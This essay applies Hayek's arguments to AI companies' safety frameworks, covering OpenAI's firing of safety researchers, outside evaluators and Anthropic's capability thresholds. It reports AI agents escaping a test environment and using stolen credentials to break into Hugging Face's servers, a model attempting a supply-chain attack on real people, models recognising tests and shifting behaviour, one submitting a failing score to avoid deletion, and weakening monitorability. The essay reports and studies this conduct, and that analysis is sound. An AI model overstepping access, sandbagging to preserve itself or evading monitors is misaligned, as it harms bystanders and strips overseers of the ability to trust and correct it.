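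Gogoll applies Hayek to software companies and argues that knowledge about harm is harder to use than knowledge about costs. News of a tin shortage spreads through the price of tin, but no price spreads the news when an engineer learns that a program could hurt someone. Gogoll describes a developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but who thinks of this as a technical trade-off and may never see it as a question of privacy. Even a developer who does see it may fail to persuade colleagues, who are less inclined to trust engineers about ethics than about code.

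For these reasons Gogoll thinks that ethics training, review boards and reporting channels will each fall short if a company relies on one of them alone. The argument is mainly theoretical, and its examples don't seem to fully support the claim that any one of the obstacles is enough to block the knowledge. It also fits safety teams less well than ordinary programmers, because a safety researcher's job is to recognize danger. The worry about credibility applies better to safety teams, since executives may trust a researcher's measurements but discount the researcher's opinion that the company should wait.

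Gogoll is mostly concerned with people who mean well. Two games that Langlois uses for a different purpose show how their difficulties differ from conflicts of interest. In the first, two drivers approach each other. Each gets 2 points if both keep right, gets 0 if both keep left, and loses 10 if they choose differently. Neither gains by deceiving the other, so all they need is a rule they both know. In the second, the police question two bank robbers separately. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both confess, each serves seven. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Whatever one robber does, the other does better by confessing, and just announcing a rule of silence won't change that.

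An employee who has found a danger and doesn't know whom to tell is in a position similar to the drivers', and clear procedures would help. If managers would rather not hear about the danger because dealing with it would delay a product, the company has a conflict of interest that a better reporting form won't remove.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Around the end of September, OpenAI fired both of them, along with Jasmine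 Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. The company did not connect the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

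The dismissed employees give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their October 8 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that humans can still check how the models reason. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. All three denied leaking to the press.

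Wang's case is different. OpenAI told her it was firing her for gaining access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Whoever is right, the dispute has little to do with whether safety knowledge reaches the people who need it.

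How to interpret the case of Korbak and Balesni depends largely on whether OpenAI had clear rules. If it did, it faced the control problem that Jensen and Meckling described. A company can let its staff use their own judgment with outsiders only if it trusts them to keep some things private, and details of how a model broke into another company's servers are an obvious candidate. If OpenAI was still writing the rules, the researchers had to fill the gaps themselves, as Hayek expected members of an organization to do. Firing people for filling them wrongly would teach everyone else to ask permission first or keep quiet. The company has given no details and the researchers have an interest in their own version, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

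Korbak and colleagues argued that the damage went beyond their own jobs. They wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety. They asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations, a modest request that OpenAI could grant without conceding anything about the dismissals.

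### Outsiders who talk to staff

Outside evaluators can pass on knowledge that a chain of managers would convey poorly. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the result fell well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organizations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research disclosed that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

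Von Arx said employees are valuable to outside researchers because "they tell you what you're missing". A list of approved employees works against this, because whoever draws it up must already know who has something useful to say. It is also likely to discourage employees who worry about a manager's reaction. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. There are also legitimate reasons for some limits, since internal messages are full of trade secrets and security details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right both to welcome the program, noting that nobody forced OpenAI to create it, and to judge that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

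### Staff doubts about the strongest models

Mills's November 24 report for Axios suggests that the worry extends well beyond three former employees. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. The sources said those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but we can't tell from them what share of the staff agrees, and alarmed people are probably more likely to call a reporter.

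Some employees said that their executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are, which is a complaint about knowledge. Others feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which executives could do even if they understood the risks perfectly. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It added that it had recently delayed training a model to allow for more security.

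If an AI company's executives go ahead with a dangerous release, competition and money are probably likelier explanations than ignorance. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, so executives there almost certainly knew that many of their staff were concerned. Mills notes that Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Executives who say such things in public have heard the general warning, though they may still have missed details that only a few engineers know.

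Better channels would also bring executives conflicting views, because employees disagree. Some told Mills that researchers can solve the control problem, and others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". In that case, no employee would have the knowledge the company lacked, so no rule about who may talk to whom could supply it.

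## Do capability thresholds claim knowledge that nobody has?

Even if a company's staff speak freely, they can't share knowledge that none of them has. Yet to write a safety framework, the company has to say in advance which abilities of future models would be dangerous and what it will do about them. Hayek attacked this sort of confidence most directly in his 1974 Nobel lecture.

### The lecture of 1974

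In *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) said that economists had "made a mess of things". Most of them had advised governments that keeping total spending high enough would keep people in work, and by 1974 inflation was accelerating. Hayek instead blamed unemployment on a mismatch between the goods people wanted to buy and the goods workers were employed to make. He couldn't support this with figures, because nobody knows which wages and prices would remove the mismatch. Economists could measure total spending and total employment, which roughly rise together, so they treated spending as the only cause that mattered. He argued that a false theory can therefore have better "scientific" evidence behind it than a true one.

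Hayek thought economists went wrong by imitating physicists. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from averages, without following any one molecule. That doesn't work for what the scientist Warren Weaver called "organized complexity", where the result depends on how particular elements connect. Hayek thought markets were like this. If someone collected all the relevant facts, a computer could easily work out the rest, but nobody can collect them.

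Hayek compared the situation to a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict who would win. No spectator knows these things, but one who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which is being played and what kinds of action to expect. Hayek called this second kind of forecast a pattern prediction because it gives the general kind of outcome without the details. He insisted that pattern predictions count as science because they can turn out false. Though they are vague, he preferred them to "a pretence of exact knowledge that is likely to be false".

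Critics have good grounds for applying Hayek's argument to AI companies. Whether a model contributes to a biological attack depends on who uses it, what they already know, whether they can get the equipment, whether a supplier becomes suspicious, and what they could have learned from a library. A company can't observe most of this. It can observe how many virology questions a model answers correctly, so it relies on tests of that kind and uses a score that is easy to collect as a proxy for a danger that nobody can measure. Executives then turn away customers and delay products because of the score. Hayek worried most about what people do with such false confidence. He saw little harm in a physicist attempting the impossible, since the attempt might at least lead to a discovery, but he thought that the same mistake in social matters tends to give some authority a new power to coerce people.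 AI companies have no such power over outsiders, but the rest of his criticism applies to them.

Meta came close to the mistake Hayek saw in economists who left out causes of unemployment that they couldn't measure. Its February 2025 framework considered a catastrophe only if Meta could identify a causal pathway leading to it and define scenarios along that pathway that it could simulate. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that failing to find a pathway doesn't mean none exists. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but it gives only their own views.

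Some of what a threshold refers to isn't social, though. Whether a model can write out a working laboratory procedure is a fact about a machine, which engineers can test as often as they like. Hayek's lecture gives less reason for doubt here. But he grouped much of biology with the social sciences, and a trained network may belong there too, because its behavior depends on how billions of numbers combine.

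A threshold can also start out as a legitimate pattern prediction. An example is "Sooner or later, models will give novices help that only experts could give before", which predicts a kind of event without specifying when it will happen, which model will be involved or who will misuse it. A company claims more when it adds that a particular test will show when models have reached that point and that a particular safeguard will be enough.

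### Four forecasts in one threshold

Take Anthropic's threshold for models that can significantly help novices with chemical or biological weapons. Anyone who counts on it for protection is counting on four forecasts:

1. The danger will take the named form, so that the thing to worry about is a novice with a helpful model.
2. Tests will detect the ability when a model has it.
3. Harm would follow if the company did nothing.
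4. The chosen safeguard will be enough to prevent it.

If each of the four forecasts is 80 percent likely to be right, independent of the others, the probability that all four are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. To be 80 percent sure of all four, the company would need to be about 95 percent sure of each.

The 80 percent figure is invented, and the forecasts are probably not independent, because a company that understands a danger well is likely to design both better tests and better safeguards. The chance that all four forecasts hold would be 80 percent if they always failed together, and only 20 percent if no two ever did. The arithmetic shows that someone can find every part of a threshold plausible and still have good reason to doubt the whole, but it doesn't show that thresholds usually fail.

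The consequences of a mistake also vary. A company that adds safeguards when no harm would have followed without them has wasted money and inconvenienced some chemists. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company may release the model believing it is safe. Much of the disagreement about thresholds arises because people differ over which error they fear more.

### Whether the danger will take the named form

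Anthropic says that it relies on having thought of the right dangers. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on eight claims to argue that misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) pose little risk, and one of those claims is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

There are several reasons to doubt claims like this. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, pointed out that Anthropic assessed models one at a time under the first version of its policy, although an attacker might combine several models that are each below the threshold. The policy also counted only devastation "directly caused" by a model, which would exclude, for example, a war that resulted from an AI arms race.

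A company may foresee a danger without knowing which ability will let a model cause it. Collman and colleagues name three abilities that they think would each be enough for a model to enable an engineered pathogen: extensive hands-on biological know-how, a great capacity to learn arbitrary skills, or a talent for long-term planning and delegation. A company that watches only for biological know-how could miss a model that lacks it but can plan well and hire people who have it.

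In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic recognized that very persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitment about them, saying that nobody understood the ability well enough. Hayek might have approved, since it is modest not to write a rule about something one doesn't understand. But the same policy called for a compelling case that the threats the company wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reasonably call persuasion an obvious counterexample. A company can leave a danger off its list because it doesn't understand it, but it can't then cite the list as evidence that the dangers it omits are minor.

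Some problems have since appeared at a stage that early frameworks barely covered. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy set standards for deploying models and for protecting them from theft, but none for training them, which Collman and colleagues called a glaring omission. By August 2026, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause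 a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers. Anthropic had evidently learned something, but its framework was incomplete at the start because it focused on customers and thieves.

### Whether tests will detect it

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't say with any confidence whether they had crossed it.

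The company's example was biology, where neither the quick tests nor the slow laboratory trial had settled how dangerous its models were. Better trials would only partly solve this, because a trial tests the model available when it began. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the company releases a stronger model every three. If volunteers using the old model do alarmingly well, the newer models are presumably at least as dangerous. If they do badly, the result is reassuring only about the old model, which most customers have stopped using by then.

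So slow trials are mainly useful for showing that current models are dangerous, and quick tests for showing that weak models are safe. A model that does well on the quick tests before any trial has shown it to be dangerous is in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". The company had expected that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty about such models left it with a weak case.

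Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

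The wording was also ambiguous. One version of the threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI itself would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Researchers who get twice as much done may not double the pace of improvement, because they may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic explained in April that it meant AI would improve twice as fast.

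Some flaws in the tests are ordinary and fixable. Reviewing its first year of testing in 2024, Anthropic found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it try several times or reason step by step. Another flaw was harder to fix. The first policy had mentioned a safety buffer for models scaled up sixfold, but Anthropic said its techniques couldn't predict with confidence whether a test left that much room, so it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Its view that the risk was minimal also depended on a forecast that abilities would improve smoothly with scale.

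In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having settled whether the model had reached the capability threshold that required them. It had started preparing earlier, after finding that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards but that a successor soon might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this preparation as done in anticipation of near-future models. Anthropic said the early start let it refine the safeguards before it needed them, and that it might relax them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

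When a company applies a safeguard on the basis of an unclear result, its tests don't have to find the exact point where danger begins, though they could still do harm by wrongly clearing a dangerous model. This approach works well when the safeguard is cheap. Anthropic reported that the cost of this one was reasonable, but warned that the cost of safeguards for more capable models might not be.

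### Models that recognize tests

A more worrying problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested (evaluation awareness). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation four times out of five, compared with 72 percent of the time for the previous model. The share of interactions in which the model disclosed this awareness fell from 11 percent to 2.3 percent between the two models, so testers who relied on disclosure by the newer one would have missed nearly all the cases.

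Newer models seem to act on their awareness of being tested more often. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. It had in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) discusses these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, in direction or size.

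Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model came across a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching, as most people do.

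Hsu and Arnesen then looked for a cause. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Giving the correct purpose and giving an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap was also largest among the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning that would stop it in real use. If this is right, evaluators would have to find out what purpose each model attributes to each test, rather than just assume that models are somewhat more dangerous than they look in tests.

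A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. They advise treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the belief that nothing is real. That seems wise, since a model that reaches this belief through invalid reasoning during a test can presumably do so elsewhere.

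A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for tests of what it chooses to do. For tests of what it can do, which capability thresholds depend on, awareness matters mainly if the model underperforms on purpose. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. One case doesn't show that this is common, but low scores, which used to be the most trustworthy results from the quick tests, are now somewhat weaker evidence of safety.

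Companies can also monitor models in use, often with a second AI model that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning. This could catch what a test missed, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release testing shows several of the properties that make monitoring possible weakening. In May 2026 the institute had published an account of how people were likely to lose oversight of AI unless someone intervened. Six months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found many of these properties declining, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute's forecast was well worth making even though it was somewhat wrong about the speed. It got the pattern right, which is close to what Hayek thought a science of complex things could achieve.

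### Whether harm would follow, and whether safeguards will hold

It is very hard to check whether harm would follow without a safeguard. Anthropic aims to block only help that adds to what people can already do without language models. That requires knowing how far would-be attackers would get with textbooks, search engines and each other. The evidence gets worse once the safeguard is in place, because if no attack happens, the classifiers may have stopped one, or nobody may have been both willing and able to try. An economist could at least compare unemployment under different policies, but a company can't estimate how often catastrophes would happen by counting them if it hopes never to see one.

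Numerical thresholds don't help much. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for such figures and worried that a developer could argue for a higher cutoff to face lighter rules. Yet the Future of Life Institute marked companies down for having no numerical thresholds. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a word like "significantly", but a number can also suggest a precision nobody has. Hayek would probably have preferred the less precise wording, but he never had to check whether a company was keeping its promise.

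Anthropic expected people to discover new jailbreaks that would get past its classifiers, and planned to find them through rewards for outside testers and other monitoring. It would then generate artificial examples resembling each new jailbreak and train a new classifier on them. So the company is forecasting that it can block new jailbreaks before attackers do serious damage with them, which is more plausible than claiming there will be none. Collman and colleagues, judging policies from before those classifiers went into use, wrote that protections against jailbreaks usually fail within days or minutes of a model's release. How much such a failure matters depends on whether the jailbreak exposes a few facts or the whole sequence of instructions.

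Anthropic made no detailed forecast for much more capable models and deliberately left its higher safety levels largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models would be like. Kasirzadeh thought this could breed complacency, since a company can always put off hard measures to a level it has yet to define. Hayek's lecture suggests a kinder view, that the company was refusing to claim knowledge it didn't have. But this didn't make the safeguards easier to provide. By February 2026, Anthropic was citing a RAND report for the claim that the strongest standard of protection against theft, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable hacking institutions, was "currently not possible".

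### The case for more caution

Collman and colleagues think the frameworks are overconfident and conclude that companies should be far more careful. They review five frameworks, four from early 2025 and OpenAI's from 2023. They begin by contrasting AI with ordinary engineering. A bridge collapse won't kill a billion people, and the bridge's builders know roughly how bad the worst outcome could be. Developers of frontier AI don't know how bad their worst outcome could be, and some of them talk about human extinction.

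Collman and colleagues compare managing AI risk to walking through a minefield. A walker should avoid the mines that the detector finds, try to improve the detector, and allow for mines that it can't find yet. The frameworks make some attempt at the first task and a weaker one at the second, but they barely address the third. OpenAI did promise to look for "unknown-unknowns" and to track new categories of risk as they emerged. Collman and colleagues reply that a danger can kill people who don't know it exists.

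Anthropic wrote that its basic safeguards were appropriate for all its current models, and the essay inserts "we believe" into the sentence. It makes similar insertions in Google DeepMind's text, so that safeguards apply to models that DeepMind assesses as dangerous instead of to models that are dangerous. The wording matters because a test that fails to find an ability shows only that the testers didn't bring it out. Treating the result as a ceiling on what the model can do assumes that the tests work.

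As a remedy, they propose that companies publish probabilities. A company would estimate the total risk it is creating, the chance that its tests miss something, the reliability of its safeguards and the risk it is willing to accept, and would explain each figure. Even a rough guess would be enough for dangers nobody has thought of. They argue that a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for very different behavior from a 0.2 percent chance, and note that NASA often publishes such estimates.

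From Hayek's point of view, this is an odd remedy for ignorance. He had complained about people who trust figures because they are figures, and a company would have almost no data for estimating its unknown unknowns. Engineers who estimate a rocket's chance of failure can draw on tests of its parts and on earlier flights, and Collman and colleagues themselves say that an industry usually needs decades of trial and error to develop good risk management. But Hayek objected to false exactness, and a company that labels its estimate a guess isn't claiming much exactness. A company that had to write "5 percent, and we have little idea" would probably mislead people less than one that wrote nothing and let them assume zero. The danger is that people would drop the caveat before the figure reached a newspaper or a board meeting.

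Kasirzadeh also recommends more caution, but in a milder form. Until better tests exist, she would apply the precautionary principle to higher safety levels, so anyone who wants to go ahead has to show that it is safe. Companies would then set lower thresholds, test for longer, and release models in small steps.

### The case for less

An accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, can accept nearly everything in the last few pages and still recommend the opposite, which is to release the model, see what happens and fix any problems. On this view, if nobody knows which dangers are real, what the tests measure or whether the safeguards work, then companies are giving up real benefits to prevent imaginary harms. Nobody can list in advance either the diseases that a delayed model would have helped to cure or the ways it might go wrong.

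Both sides agree that the company doesn't know enough, but they disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Kasirzadeh puts it on the developer who wants to proceed, while the accelerationist puts it on whoever wants to hold the developer back. Ignorance can't settle who should have the burden, because whoever has it will lose when nobody can prove anything.

Both sides also make confident forecasts. Collman and colleagues say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's level of understanding, disaster is the most likely outcome. This is arguably a pattern prediction, since they don't say how the disaster would happen. The accelerationist is just as confident that new technology usually does more good than harm and that people can correct mistakes as they go. Hayek's lecture doesn't show which pattern AI will follow. Someone who believes neither forecast has no grounds for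 thinking that ignorance is a reason to go faster or to halt.

### What the word "if" removes

A conditional promise doesn't predict when a danger will arrive, which gives defenders of thresholds a good reply to the charge of speculation. Anthropic described its first policy as an attempt to deal with risks that didn't yet exist but could emerge quickly. In September 2023 its models were essentially chat programs, and by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. The company didn't need to forecast when any of these changes would come. If models had stopped improving in 2023, its promise of stricter safeguards would have required little more than running the tests.

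This removes only half of the first forecast, since the company no longer has to predict that the named danger will turn up. It still has to assume that no serious danger will come in another form, and it still depends on the tests, on its view of what would happen without a safeguard, and on the safeguard itself. Even if we drop the first forecast entirely and keep the invented figure of 80 percent for each of the other three, all three would hold only about 51 percent of the time.

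The reply works much better against the accelerationist than against Collman and colleagues. An accelerationist who complains that companies hold back products because of science fiction has to explain what is wrong with a rule that holds nothing back until a model shows signs of the ability. The accelerationist can still object that an ambiguous test can trigger unnecessary safeguards, as may have happened with Opus 4. But that mistake meant some extra computing and a few blocked questions, and the company could reverse it.

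Collman and colleagues fear dangers that no company has listed, and conditional commitments offer no protection against them. A promise about biological weapons requires almost nothing of a company if its models never become good at biology, so it does almost nothing about a model that is bad at biology but causes harm through an ability nobody thought to test.

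## Can fixed rules be a sensible answer to ignorance?

At the end of *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek argued that people who can't foresee the facts have good reason to adopt rules, and to follow them even when they know something that seems to count against doing so. His argument suggests that a company may have reason to make promises in advance even if the forecasts behind its thresholds are doubtful, rather than wait to decide about each model once it has the facts.

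### Hayek's case for disregarding facts

Most of the 1964 essay is about how rules coordinate different people. In its closing pages, Hayek extended the idea to the successive decisions of "a single individual or organization". Neither can plan the distant future in detail, because neither yet knows the facts it will face. But both can adopt a few abstract rules, which make the general pattern of their conduct predictable and leave the details open.

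Someone who follows a rule bases the decision on a few kinds of fact and ignores the rest, including facts that they know and that would matter if they knew everything. Hayek admitted that this sounds paradoxical, but he argued that the facts we happen to know about a case are an accidental sample of all the facts that bear on it. If a kind of action usually does more harm than good, learning of a few good consequences in one case shouldn't persuade us to take it, since there are probably bad ones we can't see.

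Mountaineers often agree to turn back at a set hour, wherever they are. When the hour comes, the summit may be close, the sky may be clear, and everyone may feel strong. These facts all favor going on, but the climbers can't see the weather behind the ridge or know how tired they will be on the way down. Executives in the week of a product launch are in a similar position. They can easily learn that customers are waiting and that early testers had no trouble, but they can't easily learn what a stranger will do with the model in six months.

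Hayek wrote that modern democratic legislation, which tries to solve each problem "as it comes on its specific merits" rather than by fixed rules, had probably produced the most irrational and disorderly arrangement of affairs that people ever deliberately decided on. This is surely an exaggeration, and he gave no example, but he clearly didn't value flexibility for its own sake.

### Rule or detailed plan?

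This argument supports abstract rules, not detailed plans, but a company can write either as an if-then commitment. The essay suggests some ways to tell them apart. A rule covers a whole class of cases and is stable enough for people to rely on. It also leaves the means to whoever carries it out, since that person knows things the rule's author doesn't.

If-then commitments are usually general. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons applies to any model with the relevant ability, however much money it might earn. Anthropic's most general commitment, which was the basis for all its thresholds, was not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

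Anthropic's policy at first allowed too little freedom over means, but it improved. The first version required testers to spend 1 percent of computing power on getting the best out of a model and to rely on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped both requirements in October 2024, explaining that such methods go out of date and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one. It also began to specify what its safeguards had to achieve instead of listing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) called a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". Hayek would probably have welcomed these changes, because knowing which test works best this month is knowledge of time and place.

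A company can take this only so far. If a rule requires only "adequate" safeguards, whoever decides what is adequate also decides what the rule requires. To restrain anyone, a rule has to specify some facts that people can recognize.

Stability is the hardest to judge. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it would activate later that month for Claude Opus 4. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. This reasoning is plausible, but it was just as plausible a year earlier, when the standard didn't yet apply to any model.

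Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments, now works at Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some people had believed the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake, removing a requirement it couldn't meet, or both.

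### An illustration with numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows when a crude rule does better than a well-informed judge. Suppose the right amount of safety testing before an AI model's release averages ten weeks, with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a typical model needs about two weeks more or less than ten.) Suppose also that the harm from a mistake grows with its square, so being wrong by two weeks is four times as bad as being wrong by one.

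A company that always tests for ten weeks has an expected squared error of 4, which is the variance. If a company judges each model separately, its estimates have random errors with a variance of 1, and commercial pressure also makes every estimate *b* weeks too short. Its expected squared error is 1 + *b*². Judgment therefore has the lower expected error only if *b* is less than √3, or about 1.7 weeks.

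A company can also treat ten weeks as a minimum and use its judgment only to add more. If the models' needs and the random errors both follow bell curves, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Bias toward too little testing | Always ten weeks | Judgment alone | Ten weeks as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 week | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 weeks | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 weeks | 4 | 10 | 3.5 |

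Relying on judgment alone is best if the executives are nearly unbiased, but terrible otherwise. The minimum is never terrible, and it beats both alternatives once the bias passes about 1.3 weeks. Anthropic's old pause commitment was also a minimum, so the company was free to be more careful than the policy required.

Hayek's argument is about ignorance, not bias. In the model, ignorance makes the random errors larger. If their variance rises above 4, even an unbiased judge who takes every estimate at face value does worse than the fixed rule. But with an error variance of exactly 4, a more careful judge who averaged each estimate with ten weeks would have an expected squared error of only 2. So ignorance alone doesn't make a fixed rule better for people who know how far to trust their evidence. Hayek also has to assume that people make too much of the facts they happen to have, a psychological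 claim that is probably true.

The model makes the fixed rule look better by setting it at exactly the right average. A rule of thirteen weeks would have an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13, and judgment would beat it unless the bias reached about three and a half weeks. The model also treats too much and too little testing as equally bad, which few people believe when the possible harm is a catastrophe. If too little testing is the worse mistake, a bias toward too little does more damage than the table shows.

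### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

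Anthropic replaced the pause with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the Risk Reports, it must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The Roadmap lists what the company calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and the company promises to grade its progress on them openly. One goal is to log all critical work on developing AI and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble. Another is for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to do so. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it is failing to reach it.

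By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two goals by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It's good that it reported this, but launching projects and writing reports are among the easier things for a company to promise, so the harder goals will be a better test of whether publicity is enough.

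Anthropic's official reason for the change was that one company's pause could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. Karnofsky, giving his own views and not the company's, added reasons that have more to do with knowledge. He thinks a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company foresaw the future well enough to choose the right commitment, but harder to do the right thing if it didn't.

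He has examples of each. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the old policy, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made clear to all of them that it mattered. He is less sure about security. The old policy focused attention on preventing the theft of model weights, and he worries that the company therefore neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would protect it against a wider range of threats. If so, Hayek would have recognized the problem, since people working on security every day could probably see better uses for their time, but the company had already set their priorities.

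The next level of safeguards was a bigger problem. People generally understood it to require protection against hackers backed by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that AI models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could plausibly be ready by then only if it paused, perhaps for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect would be similar. In terms of the model, the company had set its rule nearer to fifty weeks than to ten. If that is right, even quite biased judgment could do better than the rule.

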